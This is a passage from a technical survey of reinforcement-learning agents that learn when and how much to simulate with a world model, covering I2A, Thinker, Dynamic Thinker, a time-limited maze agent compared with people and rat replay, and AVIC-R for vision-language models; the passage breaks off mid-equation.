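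Since simulated actions are discrete choices, the rollout policy could learn by reinforcement, as the metacontroller's manager does. However, Buesing and colleagues expected this to be slow, because it is hard to tell which simulated action deserves credit for a real reward many steps later. They instead gave the model the policy's probabilities, such as 0.7 for left and 0.3 for up. The model can process such a mixture, so the gradient can run from the agent's real rewards back through the encoder and the model to the rollout policy.

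However, the model had learned only from single actions, so its predictions for mixtures of actions could be meaningless. To reduce this risk, Buesing and colleagues experimented with an entropy penalty, which pushes the policy towards one clear choice. This is the reverse of the entropy bonus used to train the metacontroller.

With the single-future model, learning to query did best on Ms. Pac-Man, narrowly ahead of distillation, and both beat a policy that simulates random actions. With the sampling model, learning to query improved slowly at first but performed best by the end. Buesing and colleagues call the improvement "consistent (if modest)". They also describe random simulation as a strong baseline, so most of the benefit in this game seems to have come from having predictions at all, and less from choosing which to request. The agent ran five fixed-length rollouts before every decision,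 so these experiments do not measure what it could have gained by also choosing when to simulate.

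## Thinker: the world model as part of the environment

I2A's rollouts always have the same structure, and its rollout policy needs its own training rule. Thinker (Chung et al., 2023) removes both restrictions by making the world model part of the environment. The agent keeps its ordinary actions, which change the real game, and gains new ones that only move it around inside the model. One network chooses both kinds of action, and the same rewards train both.

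Thinker changes only the environment, so a designer can train the agent with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Chung and colleagues used IMPALA, a standard model-free method that trains a policy alongside an estimate of the return.

### Moving through the model

Before each real step, the agent takes K − 1 *imaginary steps*. In each one it picks an action to simulate and decides whether to continue from the predicted state or reset to the real one. A depth limit L forces a reset after L simulated actions in a row, because a learned model may be inaccurate further ahead. Chung and colleagues give an example with K = 6, L = 2 and two possible actions, a and b:

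1. The agent simulates b from the real state and resets.
2. It simulates a and stays at the predicted state.
3. From there it simulates b. This reaches the depth limit, so the agent returns to the real state although it did not choose to reset.
4. It simulates a again, which takes it back to the state from step 2.
5. It simulates a once more and resets.
6. It takes a real action, either a or b.

The agent has now visited four predicted states: b, a, a–b and a–a. The five imaginary steps needed only four predictions because the model is deterministic and the program can store its results. Like the imagination-based planner in its mazes, a Thinker agent has to retrace its path from the root, which uses up imaginary steps but requires no new predictions.

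### What the agent sees

If the agent were shown every predicted picture, it would have to process a very large input. A Sokoban picture has 19,200 numbers, so with K = 20 the agent would have to choose its real move using about 365,000 numbers. It would also have to learn from the game's rewards how good each predicted state is, which states belong to the same rollout, and which first move led to the best state.

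Thinker summarizes each visited state instead. The summary contains the predicted reward, an estimate of the state's value, the action that led there, and the probability that a *base policy* gives to each next action. It also lists, for each next action, the number of visits and the mean and best returns of the simulated paths through it. Thinker computes a path's return as the simple search in the I2A experiments does, by adding the discounted predicted rewards and the discounted value estimate of the last state.

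Suppose that in the example above no move earns a reward, discounting is negligible, and the estimated values are 5 for b, 4 for a, 1 for a–b and 9 for a–a. The summary of the real state then includes these figures:

| First move | Mean return | Best return | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.7 | 9 | 2 |
| b | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Action b has the higher mean return, while a has the higher best return and more visits. If the estimates are right, a is the better choice, because an agent that takes a twice in a row can expect 9. A hand-designed search uses a fixed rule in such cases, whereas Thinker learns how to weigh the figures.

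At each step, the agent receives summaries of the real state and of the state it has just reached. In Sokoban, these summaries and a few extras, such as the step number, total 79 numbers. The agent also receives the world model's internal representation of the latest state, which adds 9,216 numbers, but it never has to process all the predicted states at once.

The world model also supplies the base policy and the value estimates. One half of the model predicts images and rewards, and the other half predicts values and the agent's likely real actions. The base policy therefore imitates the agent's behaviour without running the search, much like I2A's rollout policy.

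The two halves also interact in training. Chung and colleagues use the second half to extract features from both the predicted picture and the real one, then score the prediction by comparing the two sets of features. When they compared pixels instead, the model for the game Breakout produced good pictures but left out the ball, because it occupies only a few pixels.

### Imagination without a price

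Imaginary steps bring no reward or penalty, but they take up time steps in the modified environment, so discounting would normally reduce the value of later rewards. With a discount of γ = 0.97 and K = 20, a reward one real step away would shrink to 0.97²⁰, or 54% of its value. Chung and colleagues therefore replace γ with γ^(1/K), here about 0.9985, so that the total discount over 20 steps is 0.97.

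The agent gains from an imaginary step only if the step leads to better real moves. Rewarding imagined success directly would be risky, because the agent could seek out states where the model is too optimistic. Chung and colleagues did try a bonus for raising the best simulated return, but they kept it separate from the real reward, since an agent might otherwise stand still and collect the bonus for imagining good plans. The main experiments included this bonus and faded it to zero during training, but an agent trained without it did about as well.

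Thinker is a fixed-budget agent that takes exactly K − 1 imaginary steps for every real one, so it learns what to simulate but not how much. The metacontroller and the imagination-based planner could choose how much to simulate.

### Sokoban

Chung and colleagues trained Thinker on 900,000 four-box levels with K = 20 and L = 5. After 50 million frames, it solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same algorithm without a model. The table compares Thinker with DRC, a recurrent model-free network; MuZero, which runs tree search in a learned model; and Dreamer-v3, which uses its model to generate training data.

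| Agent | After 20 million frames | After 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | **88%** | **95%** |
| DRC | 80% | 93% |
| I2A | 21% | 43% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 12% | 32% |
| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

Comparing the agents after the same number of frames favours Thinker, because it does far more computation per frame. On the same workstation, training took about seven days for Thinker, two for DRC and one for the agent without a model. Chung and colleagues did not compare the agents after equal computing time, and Thinker's two-point lead over DRC might well disappear if they did.

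Chung and colleagues also trained agents with smaller values of K. K = 10 already gave the best performance, and even K = 2, which allows a single imaginary step per move, beat the agent without a model. K = 1, which allows no imaginary steps, did worse than having no model. An agent with K = 1 still receives the value estimate and the base policy for the real state, and they suspected that it relied so heavily on the estimate that it failed to learn from the state itself. When they hid the summary at random 20% of the time, performance recovered to the level of the agent without a model. Using K = 1 as the baseline, though it seems the natural choice, would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of simulation.

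A separate experiment helps explain why ten steps are enough. Chung and colleagues fixed the base policy at slightly better than random, gave the agent an exact simulator and trained only the search. Performance improved up to K = 40, where the agent outperformed a search through every sequence of five moves, which takes 3,905 simulations. But it still solved fewer than 30% of levels. In the full system, the value estimates and base policy improve as the agent trains, and good estimates can make a long search unnecessary.

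The choice of what to simulate also mattered. Performance fell sharply when random actions replaced the ones the agent chose in imagination, even though the number of steps stayed the same, so extra computation alone can't explain Thinker's results. Random simulation had been a strong baseline for I2A on Ms. Pac-Man, but I2A's rollouts only ran forward, while a Thinker agent also has to decide where to turn back.

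Thinker tends to reset when a rollout goes badly, for example after pushing a box into a position it can't leave, and otherwise continues to the depth limit. Monte Carlo tree search, by contrast, always restarts after reaching a new state. Tree search using Thinker's trained model needed 1,280 simulations per move to match the agent with K = 20. This comparison isn't entirely fair to tree search, because the model had trained on the agent's games and its value estimates were fitted to the agent's style of play.

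The search is also easy for people to inspect, because the model produces a picture at each step. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) tested whether an observer can use such plans to predict what an agent will do. Access to the plans made predictions much more accurate, with similar gains for Thinker's learned search and MuZero's hand-designed search.

### What the agent needs in order to learn to plan

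Chung and colleagues removed parts of Thinker to find out which ones it needs. The agent learned more slowly and reached slightly lower final performance without the mean returns, best returns and visit counts. Removing only its recurrent memory left performance about the same and cut training from seven days to three. When they removed both the memory and these statistics, the agent failed to learn to plan.

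The six-step example suggests why. When the agent chooses its real move, it sees summaries of the real state and of a–a, the last state it visited. Without the return statistics, neither summary records what happened after b. An agent with memory can still recall that result from step 1, but an agent without memory has lost it.

An agent with memory but without the base policy and value estimates also failed. Removing these also removes most of the summary, because the return statistics depend on the value estimates. But another agent with memory had managed without the return statistics, so the lack of a base policy and value estimates is the likely cause. A five-move rollout often ends before any box reaches a target, so the agent must judge it mainly by an estimate of what would follow.

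Increasing the depth limit from five to ten slowed early learning and left the final performance almost unchanged.

### Atari results from 2023

On 57 Atari games, Thinker reached a median score of 261% after 200 million frames, against 102% for the same algorithm without a model. On this scale, 0% is random play and 100% is human play. The result was good for 2023 but not a record, since LASER, a model-free agent from 2020, had reached a median of 431%. Chung and colleagues did not tune Thinker for Atari, and they ran it only once on all but five of the games. In Battle Zone, one of those five, three runs scored from 31,110 to 78,740.

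The gains were largest in games with fast-moving objects. In the shooting game Phoenix, Thinker scored about 553,000 points, compared with about 18,000 for the agent without a model. The base policy, which acts without searching, scored 157,000. Much of the gain therefore came from simulation when choosing actions.

Chung and colleagues write that Thinker does poorly when single actions have little effect, because five simulated steps then cover little change. They name Q\*bert, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man as examples, but of the three, Thinker scored below the agent without a model only in Ms. Pac-Man, with 4,206 points to 7,118. It scored almost twice as much as that agent in Q\*bert and four times as much in Bank Heist. The explanation is plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

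### The case against the imagination-based planner

Chung and colleagues describe the imagination-based planner as closely related to Thinker and criticize its design on three points. They did not use the planner as a baseline, so the evidence for each point is indirect.

The best-supported criticism of the planner is that it doesn't predict future values and policies. Thinker failed without these predictions, even though it still had a memory and the model's representation of each imagined state, which is roughly what the planner works with. But this result may not apply to the planner's own spaceship task, where a chain of three ponder steps can cover the whole flight, leaving nothing beyond it to estimate.

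They also object that the planner sees predicted states without a summary of the search. The ablations offer less support for this objection, because Thinker still learned well without the return statistics if it had a memory, as the planner does. The summary made learning faster.

The remaining criticism is that training by gradients through the model mainly suits continuous actions. Thinker avoids such gradients by treating the model as a black box. Its results show that ordinary reinforcement learning is sufficient, but not that gradients would have failed. Buesing and colleagues had already used them with discrete actions, with modest success.

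Chung and colleagues also call Thinker the first agent to learn to plan with a learned model in complex environments. The word "complex" matters because Tasfi and Capretz trained a planner with a learned model on a smaller box-pushing puzzle in 2018.

### Letting the agent decide when to stop

The paper lists three main limitations: the large amount of computation, the fixed number of imaginary steps, and the deterministic model, which may not suit games with chance events. Tasfi and Capretz had already faced the second limitation. They found that their planner improved as they raised its budget from one step to three, and wanted a later version to choose the number of steps itself.

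*Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) gave Thinker that choice by adding one action, "finish search", after which the agent's next action is real. The agent also receives a penalty τ for every step, imaginary or real. Wang tested it on small knapsack problems, in which the agent picks from nine items of different weights and values without exceeding a weight limit. The best possible selection earns 1, and two harder versions add a bonus of 1 or 2 for finding it.

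The table shows part of the results. Each return includes the penalties, and "best fixed" is the best of six Thinker agents with different budgets.

| Bonus | Penalty τ | Return, learned stopping | Return, best fixed | Steps per move, learned | Steps per move, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | **0.981** | 0.962 | 7.9 | 19 |
| None | 0.002 | **0.933** | 0.900 | 3.0 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.002 | **1.899** | 1.839 | 6.9 | 13 |
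| 1 | 0.008 | 1.212 | **1.600** | 3.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.672 | **2.767** | 19.8 | 19 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | **2.789** | 2.731 | 9.8 | 19 |

Learned stopping won in 18 of the 23 combinations of task and penalty that Wang reports. Some of the advantage came from choosing better items as well as from saving steps. In the first row, the agent saved about 11 steps per move, and episodes usually last three or four moves. At τ = 0.0001, the saved steps account for only about 0.004 of the 0.019 gap in returns.

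An agent that can stop at any time could imitate one with a fixed budget, so if it does worse than the fixed agent, it has failed to learn a good policy. At the highest penalty it searched too little, perhaps because it stopped searching before it learned to use the results. With the bonus of 2 and no penalty, it searched as much as it could and still did worse than the fixed agent. A small penalty of 0.0005 halved the search and raised the return, even after subtracting the penalties. Hamrick and colleagues had found something similar with the metacontroller, which made better burns when it could stop early.

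The agent also distributed its search over the items differently in each task. Without a bonus, at τ = 0.0005, it didn't search before the first item and searched more for later ones. With the bonus of 2, where one wrong item can forfeit the bonus, it often used the maximum of 20 steps on the first item and fewer after that. Wang takes this as a sign that the agent learned where search is useful. But a fixed schedule, with a set number of steps for each item position, could produce the same pattern. Wang did not test one, and in Sivasankar's experiments such schedules did as well as the learned routers. The problems are also tiny, with 512 possible selections.

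Agima, the system in *Train An Imaginative Agent*, also varies how much it imagines, and like Thinker it can use a predicted picture in place of a real one. One experiment, run before reinforcement learning, tested how much the content of the predictions matters. On four-box Sokoban, with a real picture after every five moves, Agima solved 40% of puzzles with its own predictions, 1% when blank grey images replaced them, and 43% when the true pictures did. On Pac-Man, replacing the predictions with true pictures raised its success rate from 37% to 81%, so the world model's errors hurt performance much more there.

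In all these tasks, the real environment stays fixed while the agent thinks. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025), a theoretical study that treats thinking as actions on an internal state, has the same restriction. It names Thinker as a starting point for further work and suggests studying agents that think and act at the same time.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, tested agents that use up game time when they think. Their system, which isn't built on Thinker, combines a hand-designed tree search, trained in advance and then frozen, with a small network called a *gate* that decides how long to search. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate chooses between one and four frames of search, with 32 simulations per frame. A fast policy plays without planning while the search runs, and the move chosen by the search takes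 effect in the last frame. A longer search finds a better move but gives the game more time to change, so the system needs no artificial penalty for searching longer. In Hex and Go, the board doesn't change during the search, but the player's clock runs down.

| Game | Gate | Best fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | **2,370** | 2,149 |
| Tetris | **45.6** | 27.6 |
| Snake | **16.54** | 14.91 |
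| Speed Hex (expected score) | **0.58** | 0.43 |
| Speed Go (expected score) | **0.59** | 0.51 |

In the first three games, every budget allows the same number of simulations per frame, so the gate's advantage comes from dividing them better. How it should divide them depends on the game. In Tetris, the gate reacted at once on nearly empty boards and usually searched longer on crowded ones. In Pac-Man, it searched longest when the ghosts were far away and reacted quickly when one was close, because a long search is dangerous then, even though the next move matters most.

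The trained gates also worked without retraining when the game ran on one graphics processor and the search on another. However, the search needs an exact simulator of the game, including the moves that the fast policy makes while the search runs. The gate also sets the length of the search in advance, so unlike Wang's agent, it can't stop early when the search has found a good move.

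## A maze agent that pays for simulation in time

Muppidi and colleagues' gate uses up game time when it searches for longer. Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, had already trained a much smaller agent whose simulations similarly take up task time. It moves through a maze under a time limit and can use some of that time for rollouts. They built it as a model of how the brain plans, so they also compared it with people solving the same mazes and with recordings from rats.

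### The maze and the clock

The maze is a 4×4 grid with walls between some squares. An agent that leaves at one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Each episode lasts 20 seconds and has new walls and a new goal, which the agent can't see. The agent explores until it reaches the goal and earns a reward. The environment then moves it to a random square, and it can keep returning to the same goal for more rewards until time runs out.

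The agent is a recurrent network with 100 units. Its inputs include its location, the walls and the time elapsed. At each step it either moves in one of four directions or runs a rollout, which is an imagined sequence of up to eight moves. A move takes 400 milliseconds, so an agent that never runs a rollout can make 50 moves per episode. A rollout takes 120 milliseconds.

The training objective contains no penalty for simulation, unlike the metacontroller's. The only disadvantage of a rollout is that it takes time the agent could have used to collect more rewards. The decision to stop simulating therefore follows from maximizing the return, as in the general case that *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* studies.

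A rollout takes 120 milliseconds and a move takes 400, so a rollout is worthwhile only if it saves more than 0.3 moves on average. Suppose the agent would take a wrong turn at a junction 30% of the time, and each wrong turn wastes two moves, for an expected waste of 0.6 moves. A rollout that lowers the chance of a wrong turn to 10% saves 0.4 moves, or 160 milliseconds, which is more time than the rollout takes. If a second rollout would lower the chance from 10% to 2%, it would save only 0.16 moves, so the agent should move instead.

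The value of time also changes during an episode. If the goal is five moves away and one second remains, the agent can't reach it again, so a rollout can't affect its reward. Early in the episode, a rollout can save moves on several trips, because the walls and the goal stay where they are. A constant penalty per simulation could not represent these differences.

Graves had found no principled way to set his computation penalty unless error and computing time shared a unit. Here they do, but Jensen and colleagues still had to choose how long a move and a rollout take. They set the time per move so that the agent would make about as many moves as people do, and based the time per rollout on measurements of how fast the human brain runs through imagined sequences. A rollout that took as long as a move would have to save a whole move to be worthwhile. The durations also have little to do with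 how much computation the agent does. A move needs one update of the network, while a long rollout needs eight, plus eight predictions by the world model.

### From a rollout to the next move

When the agent chooses a rollout, the program does the following:

1. It takes the square that the world model considers most likely to be the goal and treats it as the goal throughout the rollout.
2. It copies the network's current state, meaning the activity of its 100 units, and samples a move from the agent's own policy. It leaves out the option of starting another rollout.
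3. The world model predicts the square that this move would lead to.
4. The copied network receives the input it would get in that square and updates its state, which gives a new policy for the next imagined move.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the agent reaches the imagined goal or has made eight imagined moves.
6. The agent continues from its real square and its original state. Its next input contains the list of imagined moves and a single number that indicates whether they reached the goal.

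Step 2 leaves out further rollouts, which avoids the endless nesting that I2A solved with a separate imitating network. The world model is a small network that takes the main network's state as input, and the two train together. By the end of training, the world model's predictions are almost perfect, so this agent, unlike I2A, does not have to handle a poor model.

The result of a rollout affects behaviour through the extra input in step 6, which changes the network state that the policy depends on. The network's weights stay fixed after eight million episodes of training, so the agent learns how to respond to a rollout during training and only has to apply that response in a new maze.

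To measure how the agent responds to a rollout, Jensen and colleagues stopped it just after it first found the goal and sampled rollouts until they had one that reached the imagined goal and one that did not. Both started from the same maze, square and network state, so any difference in the agent's next choice must come from the rollout. The agent became more likely to take the rollout's first move after the successful rollout and less likely after the unsuccessful one.

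This resembles REINFORCE, except that REINFORCE changes the weights, whereas the corresponding rule here would change the state $h$:

$$\Delta h \propto (R_{\hat\tau} - b)\,\nabla_h \log P(\hat\tau).$$

Here $\hat\tau$ is the imagined sequence of moves, $P(\hat\tau)$ its probability under the current policy, $R_{\hat\tau}$ a measure of how good it is, and $b$ the reference level. In the January 2023 preprint of the same paper, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar compared the direction in which rollouts shift the state with the direction this rule predicts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.39 for the first imagined move. When they changed the network's input to indicate a different imagined move, the average fell to −0.11. The trained network therefore follows the rule only roughly, although no one programmed it to do so.

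No gradient passes through the rollouts, so training never directly rewards the agent for imagining informative moves. Like I2A's rollouts, they show what the agent would probably do. The agent controls how many rollouts to run and when, but not which paths they follow.

### What the rollouts contribute

After training, about 30% of the agent's steps were rollouts. Each rollout took 120 milliseconds, and together they took up about 11% of the episode. The agent therefore made roughly 19 rollouts and 44 moves per episode, instead of 50 moves with no rollouts.

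Jensen and colleagues first tested whether more simulation leads to better moves. They made the agent run a set number of rollouts at the start of its first return trip, then banned rollouts until it reached the goal. The trip became shorter with each increase in the number of rollouts, up to at least 15. The agent rarely chose to run more than a few in a row, so it could benefit from more simulation than it normally used.

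The agent was probably right not to run more rollouts. Judging by the scale of the plot, the average trips were all between about three and five moves long, so the rollouts saved two moves at most. That is enough time for six rollouts, whereas 15 take as long as 4.5 moves.

Most of the improvement depends on the content of the rollouts, not on the extra network updates that come with them. Jensen and colleagues repeated the test with the results of the rollouts replaced by zeros. The network still ran its extra updates, but the trips became only slightly shorter. Not every recurrent network needs rollouts to make use of extra updates. The Sokoban agents in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* have no rollouts, but they refine their internal plans when an experimenter forces them to stand still for five steps.

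Neither test shows whether the agent uses its time well, so Jensen and colleagues also measured rewards over whole episodes under three conditions. The figures come from the preprint and are averages over five trained agents.

| Condition | Rewards per episode |
|---|---|
| Rollouts whenever the agent chooses | 7.54 |
| Same number of rollouts at random times | 6.75 |
| No rollouts | 6.54 |

Banning rollouts lowered the reward by 13%, even though it gave the agent more time to move. This rules out the possibility that the rollouts were a useless habit, such as one that an entropy bonus might leave behind. (Training did include such a bonus. In most tests, though, the agent took its most probable option instead of sampling, so the bonus could not make it choose inferior options at random.)

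Without rollouts, the agent used 50 moves for 6.54 rewards, or 7.6 moves per reward. With them, it used about 5.9 moves and 2.5 rollouts per reward. Each rollout therefore saved roughly 0.7 of a move on average, more than twice the time it took, though the last rollout before a move may have saved much less. The agent tested without rollouts had also learned to rely on them. An agent trained without them from the start might have learned to make better immediate choices.

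The shuffled-timing test is the most relevant one for learned metacontrol. Jensen and colleagues counted the agent's rollouts in each maze, then ran the maze again with the same number of rollouts at random steps. About four fifths of the gain disappeared, so the benefit depended on when the agent simulated, not just how much. This is stronger evidence than the metacontroller's correlation between difficulty and effort, because the researchers changed the timing directly and saw the reward fall.

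The shuffled test shows that timing matters, but not that an agent has to learn it, because random timing is a weak baseline. The trained agent simulated most at the start of a trip and when it was far from the goal, so a hand-written rule such as "run two rollouts after every return to a random square" might recover much of the lost reward.

### When the agent stops needing rollouts

Jensen and colleagues report in the preprint that the agents chose rollouts less often than chance early in training, then more often than chance, and finally less often again as their immediate choices improved. Early rollouts waste time because the world model is still wrong and, as with the metacontroller, the network hasn't learned to use the results.

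Jensen and colleagues also trained networks with 60, 80 and 100 units. At the same level of performance, the smaller networks ran more rollouts. Simulation seems to partly make up for a network being too small or having too little training to find the right move immediately. A rollout adds no information beyond what is already in the agent's inputs and weights, so a large enough network with enough training could in principle do without rollouts.

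### Comparison with people

Jensen and colleagues had 94 people play the same game online for 40 episodes, with a small bonus each time they reached the goal. They estimated how long a person thought before a move by taking the response time and subtracting the time that person needed to see the situation and press a key. They measured this delay in separate episodes in which the screen showed the best path.

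People thought longer before the first move of a trip and when they were far from the goal, and the agent ran more rollouts in the same situations. For a closer comparison, Jensen and colleagues made the agent follow each person's moves and recorded how likely it was to choose a rollout in each new square. The table shows how well this probability and the distance to the goal matched the person's thinking time. The last row comes from the preprint.

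| Measure compared with thinking time | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Distance to the goal | 0.272 |
| Agent's probability of a rollout | 0.186 |
| The same, after accounting for distance | 0.070 |
| The same, after accounting for distance and number of moves made | 0.026 |

All four correlations are weak, though the large number of moves makes them statistically reliable. A correlation of 0.186 accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in thinking time, and one of 0.070 accounts for about 0.5% of the variation left after accounting for distance. Thinking times for single moves are noisy, so no model could predict them closely, but distance alone predicts the same times better than the agent does.

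These results support the conclusion that an agent trained only to collect rewards under a time limit learned to simulate in broadly the situations in which people pause. They don't show that people run rollouts of this kind, because almost any planner that needs more time for longer routes would produce a similar pattern. The value of 0.026 is the evidence that the agent captures something beyond the effects of distance and the start of a trip.

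The preprint also shows that human players who took longer over each move chose optimal moves more often (a correlation of 0.41), but faster players collected more rewards. Some of the faster players' advantage may have come from quicker hand movements.

The agent needed millions of episodes to learn the task, while people played well after reading the instructions. The model may describe when a practised planner simulates, but it doesn't explain how people develop that habit so quickly.

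### Replay in rats

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat stands still, these neurons sometimes fire in rapid sequence, as if the rat were running along a path. Neuroscientists call this *replay*, and some think it helps the animal plan.

Jensen and colleagues reanalysed recordings that Widloski and Foster made from three rats in 37 sessions. The rats alternated between a fixed "home" location and a changing "away" location in an arena with movable walls. Before trips home, the replayed paths tended to avoid walls and pass through the goal, as the agent's rollouts do. The rat's next move matched the first replayed move 62% of the time when the replay reached the goal, and 40% of the time when it didn't. Jensen and colleagues found no such difference before trips to the away location,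 which the rats didn't know yet.

A rat might replay a route because it has already decided to take it, in which case the replay would not influence the decision. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked at series of at least three replays during a single pause. Later replays reached the goal more often than the first, although the difference was clear for the third replay (p = 0.009) but not for the second (p = 0.068). This fits the idea that each replay improves the next.

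This result could be confounded if rats stop replaying once a replay reaches the goal. Suppose they always do, and each replay has a 50% chance of reaching it. Every series of three or more replays must then begin with two failures, while the third replay still succeeds half the time, so the success rate would appear to rise even though the replays had not improved. In the artificial agent, Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling two rollouts each time, giving one to the agent and using only the other to measure success. They could not do this with rats, but they consider the confound less likely because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for the next reward anyway, so they had little reason to stop replaying early.

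The rats could replay routes during the same wait without losing time, and how long they stayed at one goal had no measurable relation to the distance to the next. The recordings are therefore evidence about what a brain simulates, but they don't show how it trades simulation against time, as metacontrol requires.

Other evidence on replay is mixed. The review *The hippocampus as a generative model* describes an experiment in which the content of replays was unrelated to the animal's next choice. The replays instead showed places where the animal had been rewarded before or had not been recently. However, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* that, in people, replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful. After the choice, replay favoured paths that people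 had visited less in the recent past. Replay may therefore serve both planning and memory, and an experiment that mixes the two could easily miss the role of replay in planning.

### Choosing what to compute as well as when

The maze agent can simulate only what would happen if it followed its current policy. *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Mattar as senior author, lets a similar network choose each query. In one task, the agent plans a route through a branching diagram of 11 states, each worth between −8 and 8 points. It can query one state at a time to learn the state's value and which states connect to it. The study returns to an explicit penalty, subtracting 0.24 points for each query.

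The agent tended to look next at states on the paths that had earned the most points so far. This preference was stronger when the penalty for each query was larger, so the penalty affected what the agent computed as well as how much. People's eye movements in the same task showed a similar preference. However, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the diagram revealed a state's value only when a person looked at it, so people were gathering information from the screen as well as thinking.

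The agent also had more help than the one in the maze. Chen and colleagues made it finish planning before it could move, and it could not query a state before querying the one leading to it. In another task, the agent had to simulate its way around a loop of nine objects, and it eventually queried the next object in the loop 97% of the time. But it had received an extra penalty for simulating objects off the relevant path, which faded to zero over the first quarter of training. Chen and colleagues added this penalty because the agent could not easily tell which of its queries had led to a reward. Buesing and colleagues had expected the same difficulty when they taught I2A what to simulate.

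An agent can also spend less time on simulation by comparing many futures at once instead of simulating them one after another. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with a separate group of neurons for each future step. Neurons for one step excite those for places the agent could reach on the next, and neurons for rewarding places receive extra input. The network then settles on a complete route. It can plan for rewards that move, because each group of neurons receives input for the rewards expected at its own step.

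This speed requires more neurons, since each additional step needs another group. The connections must also already contain the layout of the environment, or a general version that inputs can adapt. Jensen, Doohan and colleagues therefore expect brains to use both methods, planning in parallel in familiar places and searching more slowly, step by step, in new ones. Their hand-built network runs 400 updates before every move, however easy the move is, so it does not model how to decide when planning is worth the time.

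## AVIC-R: when a vision-language model should call a world model

The maze agent's world model was almost perfect by the end of training. A model that predicts how a photographed room would look from another corner is much less reliable, and each prediction takes several seconds to compute. *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies when such a prediction is worth requesting.

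The agent answers multiple-choice questions with a *vision-language model*, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Before answering, it can call a separate world model to render the scene from viewpoints that the original images don't show. In the first version, AVIC (Adaptive Visual Imagination Control), an existing model follows written prompts to decide whether to call the world model. In the second, AVIC-R, a small model is trained to decide with reinforcement learning. The manager in the 2017 metacontroller also decided whether to simulate, but it decided again after every simulation, whereas AVIC decides once, before any simulation.

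The main test is SAT-Real, a set of 150 questions about photographs. The questions cover how the camera or an object moved, what would happen after an action, which direction to go to reach a goal, and how things look from another position.

### Imagining before every answer

The always-on baseline is a system that Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MindJourney*. Its world model takes an image and a camera path and generates a video of what the camera would see. The system searches before every answer:

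1. From the original view, the world model renders the results of turning left, turning right and moving forward, with each movement repeated one to three times. This gives up to nine new views.
2. The vision-language model scores each view twice, for how useful it would be to explore further from there and for how much the view helps to answer the question.
3. The views most worth exploring become the starting points of the next round, and the most helpful ones go into a store of evidence.
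4. After at most three rounds, the model answers from the original image and the stored views.

In a diagnostic test on SAT-Real, Yu and colleagues measured 62.0% accuracy without the world model and 66.6% with this search always on. The search took about 30 times as long and used nearly 100 times as many tokens (the units of text and image data the model processes). If the agent could use imagination only on the questions where it leads to a correct answer, accuracy would be 75.3%.

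They also sort the questions into three cases. Imagination is "unnecessary" if the model is right without it (54%), "helpful" if the model is right after using it (14%), and "misleading" if the model is wrong after using it (32%). The 54% doesn't seem to fit the model's 62.0% accuracy without imagination, since by this definition the two figures should be equal.

The reason is that the definitions overlap. A question that the model gets right both ways is both "unnecessary" and "helpful", and one that imagination spoils is both "unnecessary" and "misleading". The three accuracies correspond to 93, 100 and 113 correct answers out of 150, which is enough to work out every combination:

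| | Right with imagination | Wrong with imagination |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without** | 80 | 13 |
| **Wrong without** | 20 | 37 |

The 80 questions in the first cell are 53% of the total and the 20 below them are 13%, each within about one question of the published share. "Unnecessary" must therefore mean that the model answered correctly with and without imagination, and "helpful" must mean that imagination turned a wrong answer into a right one. The "misleading" third then consists mostly of questions that the model got wrong either way, since imagination turned only 13 right answers (9% of the total) into wrong ones.

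Always-on imagination therefore corrected 20 wrong answers and made 13 right ones wrong, a net gain of seven. Reaching 75.3% would require using imagination for the 20 and skipping it for the 13, a choice that relies on hindsight, as Sivasankar's selector does.

A rendered picture may be accurate and still spoil an answer, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It may be uninformative, or the model may misread it. *Representing the Unseen* (2026), a benchmark study of imagined views, supports the second explanation, reporting that accurate imagined pictures do not guarantee good reasoning. Poor pictures are a problem too. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of predicting how objects will move, a model scored 55.7% when it answered directly and 50.7% when it first generated a picture of the outcome. The study attributes the drop to the quality of the generated pictures.

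### Gate, plan, vote and verifier

AVIC replaces the search with a *policy model*, which acts as the manager. It takes the images, the question and the possible answers as input, and outputs the gate's decision, "skip" or "call". If the decision is "call", it also outputs a plan of one to six camera movements, each of which is a 9° turn left or right or a 0.25-metre step forward.

The agent samples the policy model five times, and a majority vote decides whether to call the world model. If "call" wins, the world model renders the plans from the samples that contain one. A *verifier*, a vision-language model with its own prompt, then scores each complete sequence of views from 0 to 9 for how much it would help to answer the question. The answering model receives the original image and the highest-scoring sequence. If "skip" wins, the answering model receives only the original image.

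Plans are limited to six actions, enough to turn 54° or move 1.5 metres. The prompt advises the policy model to approximate a 90° turn with ten small ones, which exceeds the limit. On a question about turning 90°, the agent can therefore render only part of the turn and must infer the rest.

### Training the gate with GRPO

No one knows the best plan for each question, so Yu and colleagues could not train the policy model on correct examples. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of REINFORCE. For each question, the policy model makes 16 attempts, each with its own decision and plan. The answering model, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, answers after each attempt, and the attempt receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes

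$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

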